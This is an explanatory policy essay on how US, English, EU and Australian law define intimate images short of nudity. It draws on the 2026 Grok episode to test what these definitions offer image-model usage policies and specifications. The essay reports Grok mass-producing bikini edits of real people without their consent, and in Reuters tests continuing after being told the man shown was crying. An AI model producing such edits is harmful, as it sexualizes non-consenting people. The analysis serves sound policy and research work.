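# Drawing lines in graded sexual content: legal standards short of nudity and what they offer generative model policies

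## Why nudity is not a sufficient test

Image models make a picture from a written description or change a photograph that a user supplies. The companies that run them restrict sexual output, most simply by banning nudity. Many sexual requests don't break such a ban, such as some requests to change the clothes or pose of a person in a photograph. Providers tend to call the results "sexualized" in their policies, but few define the word. In its plainest sense, it covers any picture that presents a person so as to draw sexual attention, whether or not the body is bare. A *borderline edit* is a requested change that makes a picture more sexual without showing nudity or a sexual act. Such edits fall somewhere in the middle of a scale from non-sexual through suggestive to explicit, and a provider has to decide at which step, or *grade*, to stop.

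### The Grok episode

Borderline edits became a public scandal around the New Year of 2026. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), is available through its own website and app, and on Musk's social network X, where its account answers posts. Fortune (2026) traced the trouble to Grok Imagine, an image generator released in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. It reported that the trouble began in late December, when Grok apparently started granting large numbers of requests to alter pictures that other people had posted. The Decoder dates the start of the surge to 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X first restricted the feature on 8 January.

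The typical request to Grok was for revealing clothes. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) counted 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis during ten minutes of public requests on one Friday; most of the targets were young women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, found that about half of 20,000 sampled images showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. The people pictured had probably seldom requested the images themselves, since AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else.

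A filter that looked only for nudity would have passed an ordinary bikini picture. Transparent clothing, which some users also asked for, is harder to classify because the result depends on whether the filter counts a body visible through cloth as nude. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told The New York Times (2026) that nudifying tools had existed before, but none had Grok's distribution or ease of use.

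X's restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) put the share of images with minimal attire below 10% by 13–14 January, though Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X. The difference between the account and the standalone product also mattered in law.

### What regulators could reach

Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on services, so the investigation concerns whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took appropriate steps to keep it from people in the UK, and removed it swiftly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Platforms must judge for themselves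 whether a picture breaks the law, as Ofcom does not tell them which posts to take down.

Ofcom has since narrowed the case. According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator decided on 14 October to concentrate on X's duties about illegal content. It set aside, without findings, the duties to protect children from pornography, after X had closed a gap that let unverified accounts reach age-gated material. The investigation was still open at that date, with a further update due before the end of the year. It now mainly concerns intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means sexual imagery of anyone under 18, including synthetic imagery where the law says so. A bikini edit of an adult therefore counts in the case only if UK law treats the result as an intimate image.

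The Act mostly does not cover the standalone Grok service. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, pictures that the chatbot creates without searching the internet are in scope only if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must put them behind age checks, or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot. So the Act applies to an edit that Grok posts in a reply on X, but generally not to the same edit in a private session on Grok's own site. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service.

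The gap in the Act is widest for pictures that are sexual but not pornographic. An explicit image made in a private session is at least subject to the age-check rule, but no rule in the Act applies to a borderline edit. Users face a separate law, which since 6 February 2026 has made it an offence in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened its own inquiry into X and xAI on 3 February, partly to examine whether they had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

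The European Union's position is similar. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry on 26 January into whether X had done this before building Grok into the platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated the outcome as open on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk, although she considers Grok either part of X's service or a system related to it. The law is also limited in scope. According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, the DSA can reach an AI tool inside a platform it covers, but not a nudification app (software that "undresses"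 people in photographs) that falls outside its scope.

A newer provision fills part of that gap. On 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act began to prohibit AI-generated non-consensual sexual and intimate content and CSAM (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The same day, the Commission was asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews (*EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect*, 2026). For adults, whether the ban covers a bikini edit depends on which body parts the Act counts as "intimate parts".

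In the United States two state attorneys general took a route that avoids the question. Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection statutes. As OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) recounts, Virginia alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January about changes meant to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes, and it seeks $2,500 for each willful violation. A claim about deception can succeed without a court deciding what an intimate image is. (There is private litigation as well: Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, mentions a class action that three Tennessee teenagers filed in March.)

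The two sides describe the harmful images differently. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the company's reply condemned sexual content involving minors and "explicit images of real people made without their consent". The Virginia Attorney General's press release, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, lists intimate imagery and CSAM among the harms, and separately lists "other non-consensual sexualized images". A picture of a clothed adult can belong to that last category without being explicit, so the company could be sincere in its reply and continue to allow such pictures.

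### From a request to an answer

A provider that wants to stop such edits has to put that decision in writing and get software to follow it. The *usage policy* is the provider's published rules on what users may do with a model. The *model specification* describes how the model should respond, and is written for the model and the people who train and test it. A *classifier* is a system that labels a request or an image, for example as allowed or refused.

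Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an adult and asks an image model to change the person's clothes. Typically, a classifier first scores the request, and perhaps the photograph, and blocks the attempt if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise the request goes to the model, which complies, declines or offers something milder, depending on its training and its system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation). If the model produces a picture, another classifier may check it before the user receives it. The provider mostly uses its usage policy afterwards, to warn a user or close an account. Not every provider runs every stage.

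Each stage has different information, which matters a great deal for borderline edits. If a classifier receives only the finished picture of a woman in a bikini, the pixels may not show that she was wearing a suit in the original. Only a check that has the original photograph or the wording of the request can detect the change.

One line of instructions can also determine how a model handles a very large number of requests. Virginia's complaint, as OPB quotes it, alleges that Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent". *Grok'd*, a report by the research organization Centre for Information Resilience, concludes from Grok's competitors that even basic safeguards can work. It observes that ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts before it generates anything, that Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content and watermarks its images, and that abuse of either tool at scale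 has been far less visible. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison depends heavily on visibility, because Grok published its edits as replies on a social network, while a picture from an ordinary chatbot session stays with the user until the user posts it. A prohibition on explicit content also would not, by itself, rule out a picture of someone in a bikini.

### One edit, two failed tests

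Suppose a 35-year-old woman posts a photograph of herself giving a lecture in a suit, and a stranger asks an image model to keep her face and the lecture hall but put her in a string bikini. A policy that bans only nudity allows both the request and the resulting image. She still objects, because the image looks like a photograph of her, sexualizes her, and was made without her consent. The amount of skin it shows hardly matters to her complaint, which would be much the same if the model had put her in a one-piece swimsuit.

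The obvious repair is to forbid anything sexualized. Now a swimwear company asks for a different color of bikini on the adult model in its catalog, and an art student asks for a charcoal study of a standing nude. One might reply that neither picture is sexualized in the sense given above, so that the new policy need not refuse them. On paper that is right. The trouble is that somebody, or some classifier, has to apply the word to an enormous number of requests, and a word without a definition tends to collapse into whatever is easy to detect, which means bare skin, swimwear and underwear. "Minimal attire" was a sensible category for a count of Grok's output, but every page of a swimwear catalog falls into it. A policy that runs on features like these turns away the shop and the student. (The ban on nudity already turned away the student, while it let the stranger through.)

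Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A *rule*, such as "no nudity", fixes the answer in advance, while a *standard*, such as "nothing sexualized", leaves it to judgment in each case. Standards are workable in courts because judges give reasons for their decisions and other judges can overturn those decisions. An image model responds in seconds, often without giving a reason.

### Two demands on a policy

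For Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images*, testers asked Grok to alter photographs of adults and told it that the person shown did not consent. Grok put one man in a small bikini anyway, and continued after the tester wrote that the man had seen the pictures and was crying. In other cases it declined, but Reuters could not always establish why. Sometimes Grok gave no response, and sometimes it returned a generic error message or a picture of a different, apparently artificial person. It returned a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times. One of those messages cited the lack of explicit consent, which had not stopped Grok from altering the photograph of the man in the bikini.

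The first requirement of a policy is that it treat like cases alike, so it has to define what makes two cases alike. The stranger's edit and the swimwear company's edit both produce a picture of a woman in a bikini. If the policy compares only the outputs, it must give both cases the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. The cases differ in the change made to a real person's picture and in whether she consented.

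The second requirement is that an outsider, such as a regulator, a researcher or the woman in the photograph, should be able to work out which answer the policy required from the policy, the request and the result. The rule "Do not put an identifiable person into underwear or swimwear that the original photograph does not show" comes close to meeting this requirement, since a checker can compare the two pictures. "Do not produce images meant to arouse" fails it because only the user knows the purpose of the image.

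Consistency and ease of checking do not determine where the line should go, since a model that refused every picture containing a person would meet both demands. To choose which features should define the line, policy writers need some account of what it is for. Courts and regulators were working on that question long before generative models existed, in fields that developed largely apart from each other.

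Law on sexual images of children protects children from abuse and from the circulation of images of it, and the child's consent is no defense. According to Ofcom's summary of UK law, nobody may possess images of under-18s that are intimate or depict sexual activity, even if the images are artificial. Law on intimate images of adults protects a person's control over who sees them naked, partly naked or in a sexual situation, so it depends almost entirely on consent. Content standards for film and advertising protect audiences, children above all, from material that is unsuitable or that they did not choose to see. These standards mostly grade material without making it unlawful.

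A phrase borrowed from one of these fields still reflects that field's purpose. A film classifier judges how a beach scene will affect a twelve-year-old viewer and can assume that the actress agreed to appear in it. However fine the grading, it does not account for the lecturer's objection, because she is not the audience. Intimate image law can address her objection, but only if the picture shows enough to count as intimate, and a bikini may not be enough.

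## Exposure: which parts of the body count, and when covering them is not enough

Whether the bikini picture of the lecturer counts as an intimate image depends on which parts of the body the legal definition lists and what it takes to cover them. *Exposure* means how far the listed parts are visible, or how far the law treats them as visible. English law treats a woman in a bra and briefs as exposed, US federal law probably does not, and the EU's position is uncertain.

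### Three lists

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US federal law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images online, including AI-made ones. As the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains, the Act takes its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" from 15 U.S.C. 6851, a 2022 provision that lets victims of such publication sue in federal court. The definition covers a picture of an identifiable person's "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", as well as sexually explicit conduct and the display of sexual fluids on a person's body. The Act covers an AI-made or altered picture, which it calls a "digital forgery", only if the picture meets the same definition and a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic one.

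This list leaves out the buttocks, and the only part of the breast it mentions is the nipple, so a realistic nude of an adult seen from behind may well fall outside it. The parts must also be uncovered, and the provision doesn't set a minimum for how much cloth counts as covering.

The law of England and Wales has a shorter list of parts but a much wider idea of exposure. Section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, in force since 31 January 2024, explains when a photograph or film shows someone in an *intimate state*. Parliament wrote it for the offences of sharing an intimate image and threatening to share one, and the newer offence of creating or requesting a purported intimate image (a made or altered image that looks like a real intimate photograph of an adult) relies on the same description. The parts are the genitals, buttocks and breasts, and it is enough if part of one of them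 is exposed. Subsection (6) then adds three situations in which a part counts as exposed although something is in front of it:

- The part is visible through wet or otherwise transparent clothing.
- Only underwear covers the part.
- Something other than the person's clothing hides the part, and the hidden area is similar to or smaller than the area that underwear would typically cover.

Subsection (7) gives examples of what might hide the body, including an object, part of a body, or digital alteration. So a photograph of a naked man holding a hat in front of his genitals shows him in an intimate state, as does a nude photograph with a black bar across it, if the bar is small enough. A picture can also qualify without any exposure, for example if it shows someone doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual.

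An exception for things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public" excludes pictures of people in low-cut evening dresses, which a literal reading of "all or part" of an exposed breast would otherwise cover.

The EU's list comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban on non-consensual intimate material to the AI Act. The new Article 5(1)(ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's *intimate parts*, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The article doesn't define intimate parts, but recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

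Recital 12 also excludes from the ban realistic but partly nude depictions that do not reveal intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. It excludes applications in which intimate parts are not exposed as well, and mentions try-on tools, which show shoppers how clothes would look on them. Realism here concerns the person rather than the scene. A credible nude body under the lecturer's face would count even if it looked nothing like her own body and were shown on the moon, but a cartoonish or physically impossible body would not.

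### Why the lines fall in different places

Congress took its list of body parts from a law about what many people call revenge porn, such as a former partner publishing a private nude photograph. Clothing seldom matters much in such cases. Congress kept the same boundary when it reused the definition for AI-made pictures, although software can produce a picture of someone in underwear as easily as a nude.

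The list may also have been kept short for a constitutional reason. The Act punishes speech because of its content, with up to two years in prison for publishing images of adults, and the Congressional Research Service expects that a First Amendment challenge could bring strict scrutiny, the most demanding test a court can apply. It notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld comparable state laws. It compares the laws on features such as their focus on identifiable people and the mental state prosecutors must prove, not on the body parts they list, so any link to the short list is an inference. Still, a law against publishing pictures of people in swimwear would be much harder to defend than one confined to uncovered genitals and nipples.

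Parliament started with a set of inconsistent offences. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, reviewed them at the government's request, and the summary of its 2022 final report, *Intimate Image Abuse*, describes the gaps. The "upskirting" offence covered photographs of the genitals or buttocks taken beneath someone's clothing, but not photographs taken down a woman's top. The offence of disclosing private sexual images excluded pictures that someone had altered to make them sexual. The Commission wanted one definition for all the offences.

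The Commission's definition included underwear because it depended on what the picture showed, not on what the person was wearing at the time. In the Commission's example, a photograph of a breast in a bra is intimate even if the woman was wearing a top over the bra, because the photograph shows what was under the top. A definition that required bare skin would have excluded many of the upskirting and "downblousing" pictures that the Commission wanted to include. The Commission thought the law should cover images that violate someone's sexual autonomy or bodily privacy, and that a person's body in underwear was private in this sense.

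The Commission's version also went further than the one Parliament enacted. It would have covered breasts, buttocks and genitals in underwear or "anything being worn as underwear", and any picture, including an altered one, in which the person is "similarly or more exposed than if they were wearing only underwear". Most bikinis cover about as much as a bra and briefs, so they seem to meet that last test. The Commission too proposed an exception, for things ordinarily seen on a public street. Parliament replaced the general comparison with the three specific situations in subsection (6). A bikini fits none of them because it isn't underwear, is not usually transparent, and is clothing that the person is wearing. This change of wording accounts for much of the swimwear gap in English law.

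The EU's law differs in banning products as well as conduct, so a long list of body parts would have made the makers of ordinary image tools and shopping apps responsible for preventing ordinary pictures. In the preamble to the regulation, the EU concedes that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It defends the ban as "closely tailored", partly because the ban is limited to realistic depictions of identifiable people and to uses that increase nudity or explicitness.

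The definition still caused trouble in Brussels. The amendment that a European Parliament committee approved in March already referred to "the intimate parts of an identifiable natural person" (Insurance Journal, 2026). After negotiators reached a deal in May, Eunews (2026) listed the choice of definition among the practical problems still to be resolved. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament and one of the two who steered the law through it, replied that there was a list of intimate parts, but in the preamble. Agence Europe, which obtained the agreed wording, reported that the list already included exposed female breasts.

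The list appears in a recital, which guides courts in reading an EU law but does not bind anyone by itself. Recital 12 also introduces the list with "notably", which suggests that it is not complete. Providers therefore have to work with a term that the article does not define and a list that may be incomplete. Breaching one of the Act's prohibitions can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The European Commission's draft guidelines may settle some of this uncertainty. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the public consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027.

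### One photograph, five versions

Suppose someone uses an image model to make five versions of the lecturer's photograph. She is 35 and recognizable, and she has not consented to any of them. Every version is realistic and shows her standing upright, facing the camera. Only her clothing changes. In one, she wears a soaked shirt, and her breasts are plainly visible through it. In the last, she is nude, with one bar across her chest and another across her hips, each about the size of the underwear that would cover the same area.

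The table shows only whether each picture is of a kind that the law covers. Whether anybody has committed an offence also depends on other things. The US Act, for instance, punishes people who publish a picture but not those who only make one.

| Version | US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales: section 66D | EU: Article 5 with recital 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dress | No | No | No |
| Ordinary bikini | No | Probably not, though the setting leaves some doubt | Probably not; unclear if the cut bares much of the breasts |
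| Bra and briefs | No | Yes | Probably not; unclear if the cut bares much of the breasts |
| Soaked shirt, breasts visible through it | Unclear: the nipples are visible but perhaps not "uncovered" | Yes | Unclear: the breasts are visible but perhaps not "exposed" |
| Nude behind two small digital bars | Unclear, probably not | Yes | Unclear: the bars hide some intimate parts but leave much of the breasts bare |

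The wording of each law matters most for a soaked shirt. Section 66D expressly covers it. The US list depends on the meaning of "uncovered", which a court could reasonably read either way. If it means "without cloth over it", the federal Act does not prohibit publishing the picture. If it means "open to view", a breast visible through a transparent shirt is uncovered. A criminal court that finds the word ambiguous may apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about the reach of a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Recital 12 leaves a similar question open, although it would be odd to say that a picture does not reveal a breast when the whole breast is visible through the shirt. Even English law is unclear when a wet but opaque shirt clings to the body and shows its shape but no skin, because it is doubtful that the breast is then visible "through" the shirt.

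A digital bar over a real nude photograph hides something that was there, but in an AI-made picture there may never have been anything behind the bar, so it is hard to maintain that the picture depicts uncovered genitals. English law avoids this problem by comparing the hidden area with the area that underwear typically covers. That comparison is also imprecise, since boxer shorts cover much more than a thong, but a checker can apply it to the finished picture.

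The US column has a further complication because the definition in 15 U.S.C. 6851 includes "sexually explicit conduct", which it defines by reference to a federal statute on the exploitation of minors. That statute's definition includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, and in cases about minors courts have held that an exhibition can be lascivious through clothing. If a court applied the same reading to adults under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a picture of someone in underwear could count because of its pose and focus, even with nothing uncovered. The issue does not arise in the five versions above because the lecturer is only standing there.

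### The swimwear gap

No column of the table has a clear yes for the bikini, even though it was the typical request in the Grok episode. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who specializes in image-based sexual abuse, thinks a request for a "bikini" with no further detail is not strictly covered in the UK. US lawyers have reached a similar view of the federal Act. The wording of both laws supports these views, but in England small changes to the request can alter the answer. Lingerie or a transparent bikini would count as exposure under subsection (6).

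A bolder reading of section 66D probably would not close the gap, because the test is what the picture appears to show, and it appears to show a woman wearing clothes. A prosecutor might argue that the bikini, which a generative model drew over the lecturer's photograph, is itself a digital alteration, one of the things that subsection (7) says can hide a body part. Since the bikini is no larger than underwear, what it hides would then count as exposed.

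The gap affects remedies as well as prosecutions. Since 19 May 2026, US platforms have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate visual depiction within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The lecturer probably couldn't use this procedure against the bikini picture, although a platform that removes it voluntarily and in good faith is protected from liability. Even a fake nude might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that the removal provisions refer only to intimate visual depictions, while the criminal provisions refer to digital forgeries separately, so a court might conclude that platforms need not remove forgeries at all. It also gives the opposite reading, which is more natural because the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

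Underwear is the hard case for the EU. If a model puts the lecturer into opaque lingerie that covers her breasts and buttocks, recital 12 suggests that the picture falls outside the ban. A thong or a low-cut bra could change the result, because exposed buttocks and breasts are on the list, but the recital does not specify how much of either must show.

The British Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) opened an eight-week inquiry on 2 December into the use of women's and girls' images to degrade, sexualize or threaten them, including harms that current law may not fully cover. The ministry says the images need not be intimate, and its examples include altering a woman's picture with AI and posting it with derogatory comments. It hasn't yet proposed any change to the law.

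### Lists as policy material

For someone writing a usage policy or a model specification, a list of body parts has several advantages that the question "Is this sexualized?" lacks. Two reviewers can separately decide from the picture alone whether a nipple is visible, and they will usually agree. The answer doesn't depend on the user's motives, and the same picture should get the same answer next month. A provider can also show an outsider both the list and the picture so that they can check the decision.

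Some entries are harder to apply than they look. The US list refers to the female nipple and the EU's to female breasts, so a reviewer or classifier has to decide the sex of the person shown before labeling a bare chest. This is easy for many pictures, but for some pictures of transgender people, or of anyone whose build or surgery makes the chest ambiguous, the lists include no rule for deciding and the reviewer has to guess. Section 66D names breasts without mentioning sex and relies on its exception for things ordinarily seen in public to allow a man's bare chest, so the reviewer still has to decide the person's sex when applying the exception.

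A list of exposed body parts also doesn't account for pose or purpose. An adult swimmer in a racing suit may show the same skin standing on the starting block as she does lying on a bed, photographed from close up, and any list will treat the two pictures alike. The Law Commission knowingly accepted this limitation when it left out "creepshots", pictures of clothed people in public that zoom in on the breasts, buttocks or pubic area. It called the behavior unpleasant and often misogynistic, but did not think the images intimate enough to justify a criminal offence by themselves. A provider isn't deciding whom to punish and could reasonably be stricter, but it would need a criterion other than which parts are exposed.

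A list of body parts can also capture images that are not sexualized, such as a mammogram, a diagram for breast self-examination or an art student's charcoal nude. Legislatures deal with such cases through exceptions. The US Act, for example, exempts good-faith disclosures for medical, scientific or educational purposes, and the European Union's recital discusses mammograms and anatomical simulations. A model specification can include exceptions too, but a model usually has only the user's word that a purpose is medical, so each exception brings back some of the judgment that the list was supposed to remove.

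Garments cause a more basic problem for consistency. If one user asks for the lecturer in a plain black bikini and another asks for her in a plain black bra and briefs, a model could return two pictures that nobody can tell apart. In England, section 66D probably covers the second picture but not the first, and the only difference is what people call the clothes. A court can hear evidence about whether something is underwear, but a classifier that receives only the finished picture has no such evidence. If the provider's rule follows the statute, the system will either give the two pictures different answers for no visible reason or treat them alike and depart from the rule.

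A policy writer can avoid this by describing coverage instead of naming garments. The Law Commission's original comparison, "similarly or more exposed" than in underwear alone, suits this purpose better than the wording Parliament chose. It leads to the same result for a bikini and a bra, and it should also work for garments that have no settled name. Reviewers would still have to decide about sports bras and short crop tops, but they would be judging how much the garment covers, which the picture shows, rather than whether it is sold as underwear.

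However, every ordinary swimwear picture then meets the test. If the list alone decided the matter, the swimwear company from the earlier example would lose its catalog. But under the law the Commission proposed, an offence also required that the person had not consented. A model specification can use a coverage test in the same limited way, to identify the pictures that need further checks, such as whether the person is real and whether the edit reduced what she was wearing.

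A provider that serves all three markets could easily combine the lists by taking section 66D's parts, adding the pubic area and the anus, and applying the English rules on transparency, underwear and small obstructions. The result would be stricter than any of the three laws alone, but it would still allow the bikini edit. A provider that wants to refuse such edits would have to add that restriction itself.

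The same is true of body parts that are on none of the lists. The Law Commission considered images that are intimate only by the standards of a religious group, such as a picture of a woman without the clothing she wears in public for modesty. It accepted that disclosing such images can cause serious harm but left them out, because it thought the boundary would become subjective and it would be hard to establish whether the person who took or shared the picture knew that it was intimate. Those are good reasons for caution in criminal law, but they are weaker for an image model, because declining an edit punishes nobody. A provider could adopt the rule "Do not remove a head covering from a photograph of an identifiable person", and a checker with the original photograph and the result could apply it without knowing anything about the person's beliefs.

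## Context: setting, convention and graded scales

A string bikini is ordinary on a beach and startling at a staff meeting, but a definition based only on body parts treats the two cases the same way. Legislators have therefore added conditions about setting and custom. The most direct is section 66D(8) of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which excludes from the English definition of an intimate state anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding.

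### Garment or scene

Suppose two pictures of the lecturer are online. One is a real photograph of her on a beach in a string bikini. The other is her staff portrait, taken at her desk, which a stranger edited with an image model to replace her suit with the same bikini. Both leave part of her breasts bare, which is enough under section 66D, so both show her in an intimate state unless subsection (8) applies.

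It plainly applies to the beach photograph. The portrait is harder, because "kind" could refer to the garment or to the scene. If it refers to the garment and the amount of skin around it, the portrait falls outside the definition too, because people see bikinis in public every summer. If it refers to the scene, the portrait is an intimate image, because hardly anyone has seen a woman in a bikini at an office desk. The answer also matters to the stranger who typed the request, because a purported intimate image must appear to show an adult in an intimate state, as Helen Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, explains.

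The wording supports judging the portrait by the garment rather than the setting. Subsection (8) concerns a picture only "so far as" it shows someone in an intimate state, and if anything makes the portrait intimate, it is the bare skin and not the desk. The provision's history supports the same reading. The Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, a web page on its proposals, gives a picture showing only cleavage "of a kind ordinarily seen on a public street" as an example of what the offences would not cover. It separately lists a picture that shows only what the person was voluntarily exposing in public. In the cleavage example, "kind" describes how much of the breasts the picture shows, wherever the woman is.

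Reading "kind" as the scene would also have harsh results for genuine photographs. If a colleague lost a bet and sat in the office in a bikini, someone who posted a picture of her without asking could go to prison for up to six months. A court would probably hesitate to give an unclear phrase that effect.

The scene reading still has some support. The word "ordinarily" leaves open which setting is meant, and the Commission wanted the definition to depend on what the image shows, which includes the desk. This reading is also closer to the lecturer's complaint, since a good part of the insult is that she appears undressed at work. But it is the less likely of the two readings, so a provider should not assume that English law forbids the edited portrait.

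Parliament also made the exception wider than the Law Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to exclude things ordinarily seen "on a public street". People rarely wear bikinis on the street in Leeds, so the edited portrait would probably have stayed within the Commission's definition. Parliament wrote "in public", which includes beaches and swimming pools. The Commission could use the narrower phrase because it dealt with genuine beach photographs in separate tests for pictures taken in public or already shared there.

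English law protects pictures of breastfeeding even though people ordinarily see it in public, and this includes pictures of a woman rearranging her clothes before or afterwards. A woman may not mind strangers on a park bench seeing her breastfeed but still object to a photograph of it on a website. A swimmer could feel the same way, but the law makes this distinction only for breastfeeding.

Guidance for police and platforms differs on subsection (8). The UK government's *Online Safety Act* (2024), a circular for the police and other authorities, applies the exception to the whole definition. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), which tells platforms how to recognize illegal material, applies the idea only to sexual acts, and its entry on exposed breasts and buttocks has no such condition. The College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*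 (2024) lists the intimate states for officers but omits the exception.

These differences could change a decision about, for example, a photograph of a woman in a thong bikini in her own garden that a former partner posts without her consent. The statute excludes the photograph on the garment reading, but a moderator who followed Ofcom's list literally would remove it for showing exposed buttocks. The removal would break no rule, since platforms may prohibit more than the law requires. But three official bodies summarised one provision as three different tests, which suggests that a model specification relying on the word "ordinarily" may also be read inconsistently.

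### Privacy and public concern

English law also considers setting in section 66C, which exempts some sharing of genuine pictures. The exemption applies if the photograph was taken in a place open to the public, the person shown was in the intimate state voluntarily (or the sharer reasonably believed so), and the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy. The Law Commission gave a streaker at a football match and a naked protester as examples of people without such an expectation, but thought that people in a public changing room still have one.

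All this assumes that the pictured event took place. The lecturer never sat at her desk in a bikini, so we cannot ask whether she expected privacy at the time, and she did not choose to appear that way. The same goes for a nude edit of her real beach photograph, because although the beach was public, she was wearing a swimsuit there. The stranger also cannot rely on her having posted the original herself, because the exemption for pictures already shared with consent covers only the picture she shared.

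The exemption currently applies only if the photograph was really taken in a public place. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would extend it to a person who reasonably believes that it was, though the amendment still had no commencement date in the summer of 2026. Once it is in force, people who share a convincing fake of an adult sunbathing topless might be able to rely on the exemption if they reasonably believed it was taken on a real beach, but the person who made the fake could not.

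The American TAKE IT DOWN Act has comparable conditions. *Congress Passes Take It Down Act, Imposing New Burdens on Platforms* (Reddick, Rohol and Currier Stoffel, 2025) lists four for pictures of adults: the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, the picture was not voluntarily produced in a commercial setting, it is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intended or caused harm. For digital forgeries, the statute replaces the first condition with a lack of consent to the publication, which makes sense because nobody can expect privacy in a scene that never took place.

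The condition about public concern is harder to carry over. Suppose someone circulates a realistic fake nude of an adult senator during an election campaign. That the fake exists, and who paid for it, is certainly a matter of public concern. The statutory condition, however, concerns what the picture depicts, and an invented body tells voters nothing about the senator. On that reading the condition would protect a newspaper that published a genuine picture exposing real misconduct, but rarely the maker of a forgery. A defendant would answer that political satire is at the center of what the First Amendment protects, and that a crude fake of a politician can be satire. (A fake that no reasonable viewer would take for real falls outside the Act anyway.)

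The Law Commission's version of this idea was a defense for sharing in the public interest. Its example was a picture of a sexual encounter that is the only way to prove a story of substantial national interest. It distinguished this from pictures that merely interest the public. Ofcom warns platforms that they may need legal advice to weigh journalism against the privacy of the person shown. Reddick and colleagues observe that platforms in the United States have 48 hours to settle questions of privacy, commercial purpose and public concern.

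This defense is mostly irrelevant to image models because it matters for images that serve as evidence, and a newly generated picture is not evidence that anything happened. One exception is a newsroom that needs to blur or crop a genuine intimate photograph, but that edit shows less of the person.

### Religious dress

Conventions of dress differ among people in the same city, let alone the same country. The Law Commission left religious dress out of its definition. It was concerned about subjectivity and proof, and also about consistency, since people can have reasons other than religion for regarding a picture of themselves as intimate.

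Groups working with victims had pressed for a broader definition. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2021) asked for one that included images considered intimate under a woman's religious or cultural expectations. It wanted the law to cover more than religious attire and to take account of the contexts and environments that make a picture intimate.

Australia adopted such a provision in section 15 of its Online Safety Act 2021. It covers pictures, including altered ones, that show a person without religious or cultural attire that their background leads them to wear consistently in public. The picture must also show the person where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can order a picture's removal and seek civil penalties, so the Law Commission's concern about convicting someone who didn't understand the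 picture applies less there.

The provision works well for the case it was most obviously written for, in which a man posts a photograph of his former wife at home with her hair uncovered, although she always wears a hijab outside. It works less well if a stranger uses an image model to remove the hijab from a photograph of her in a busy street. The result shows her without the attire, but in a place where nobody expects privacy. One could argue that she only ever appears bareheaded in private, so any picture of her bareheaded shows private circumstances. The text does not settle whether the condition applies to the clothes or to the surroundings, and subsection (8) raises the same difficulty in England.

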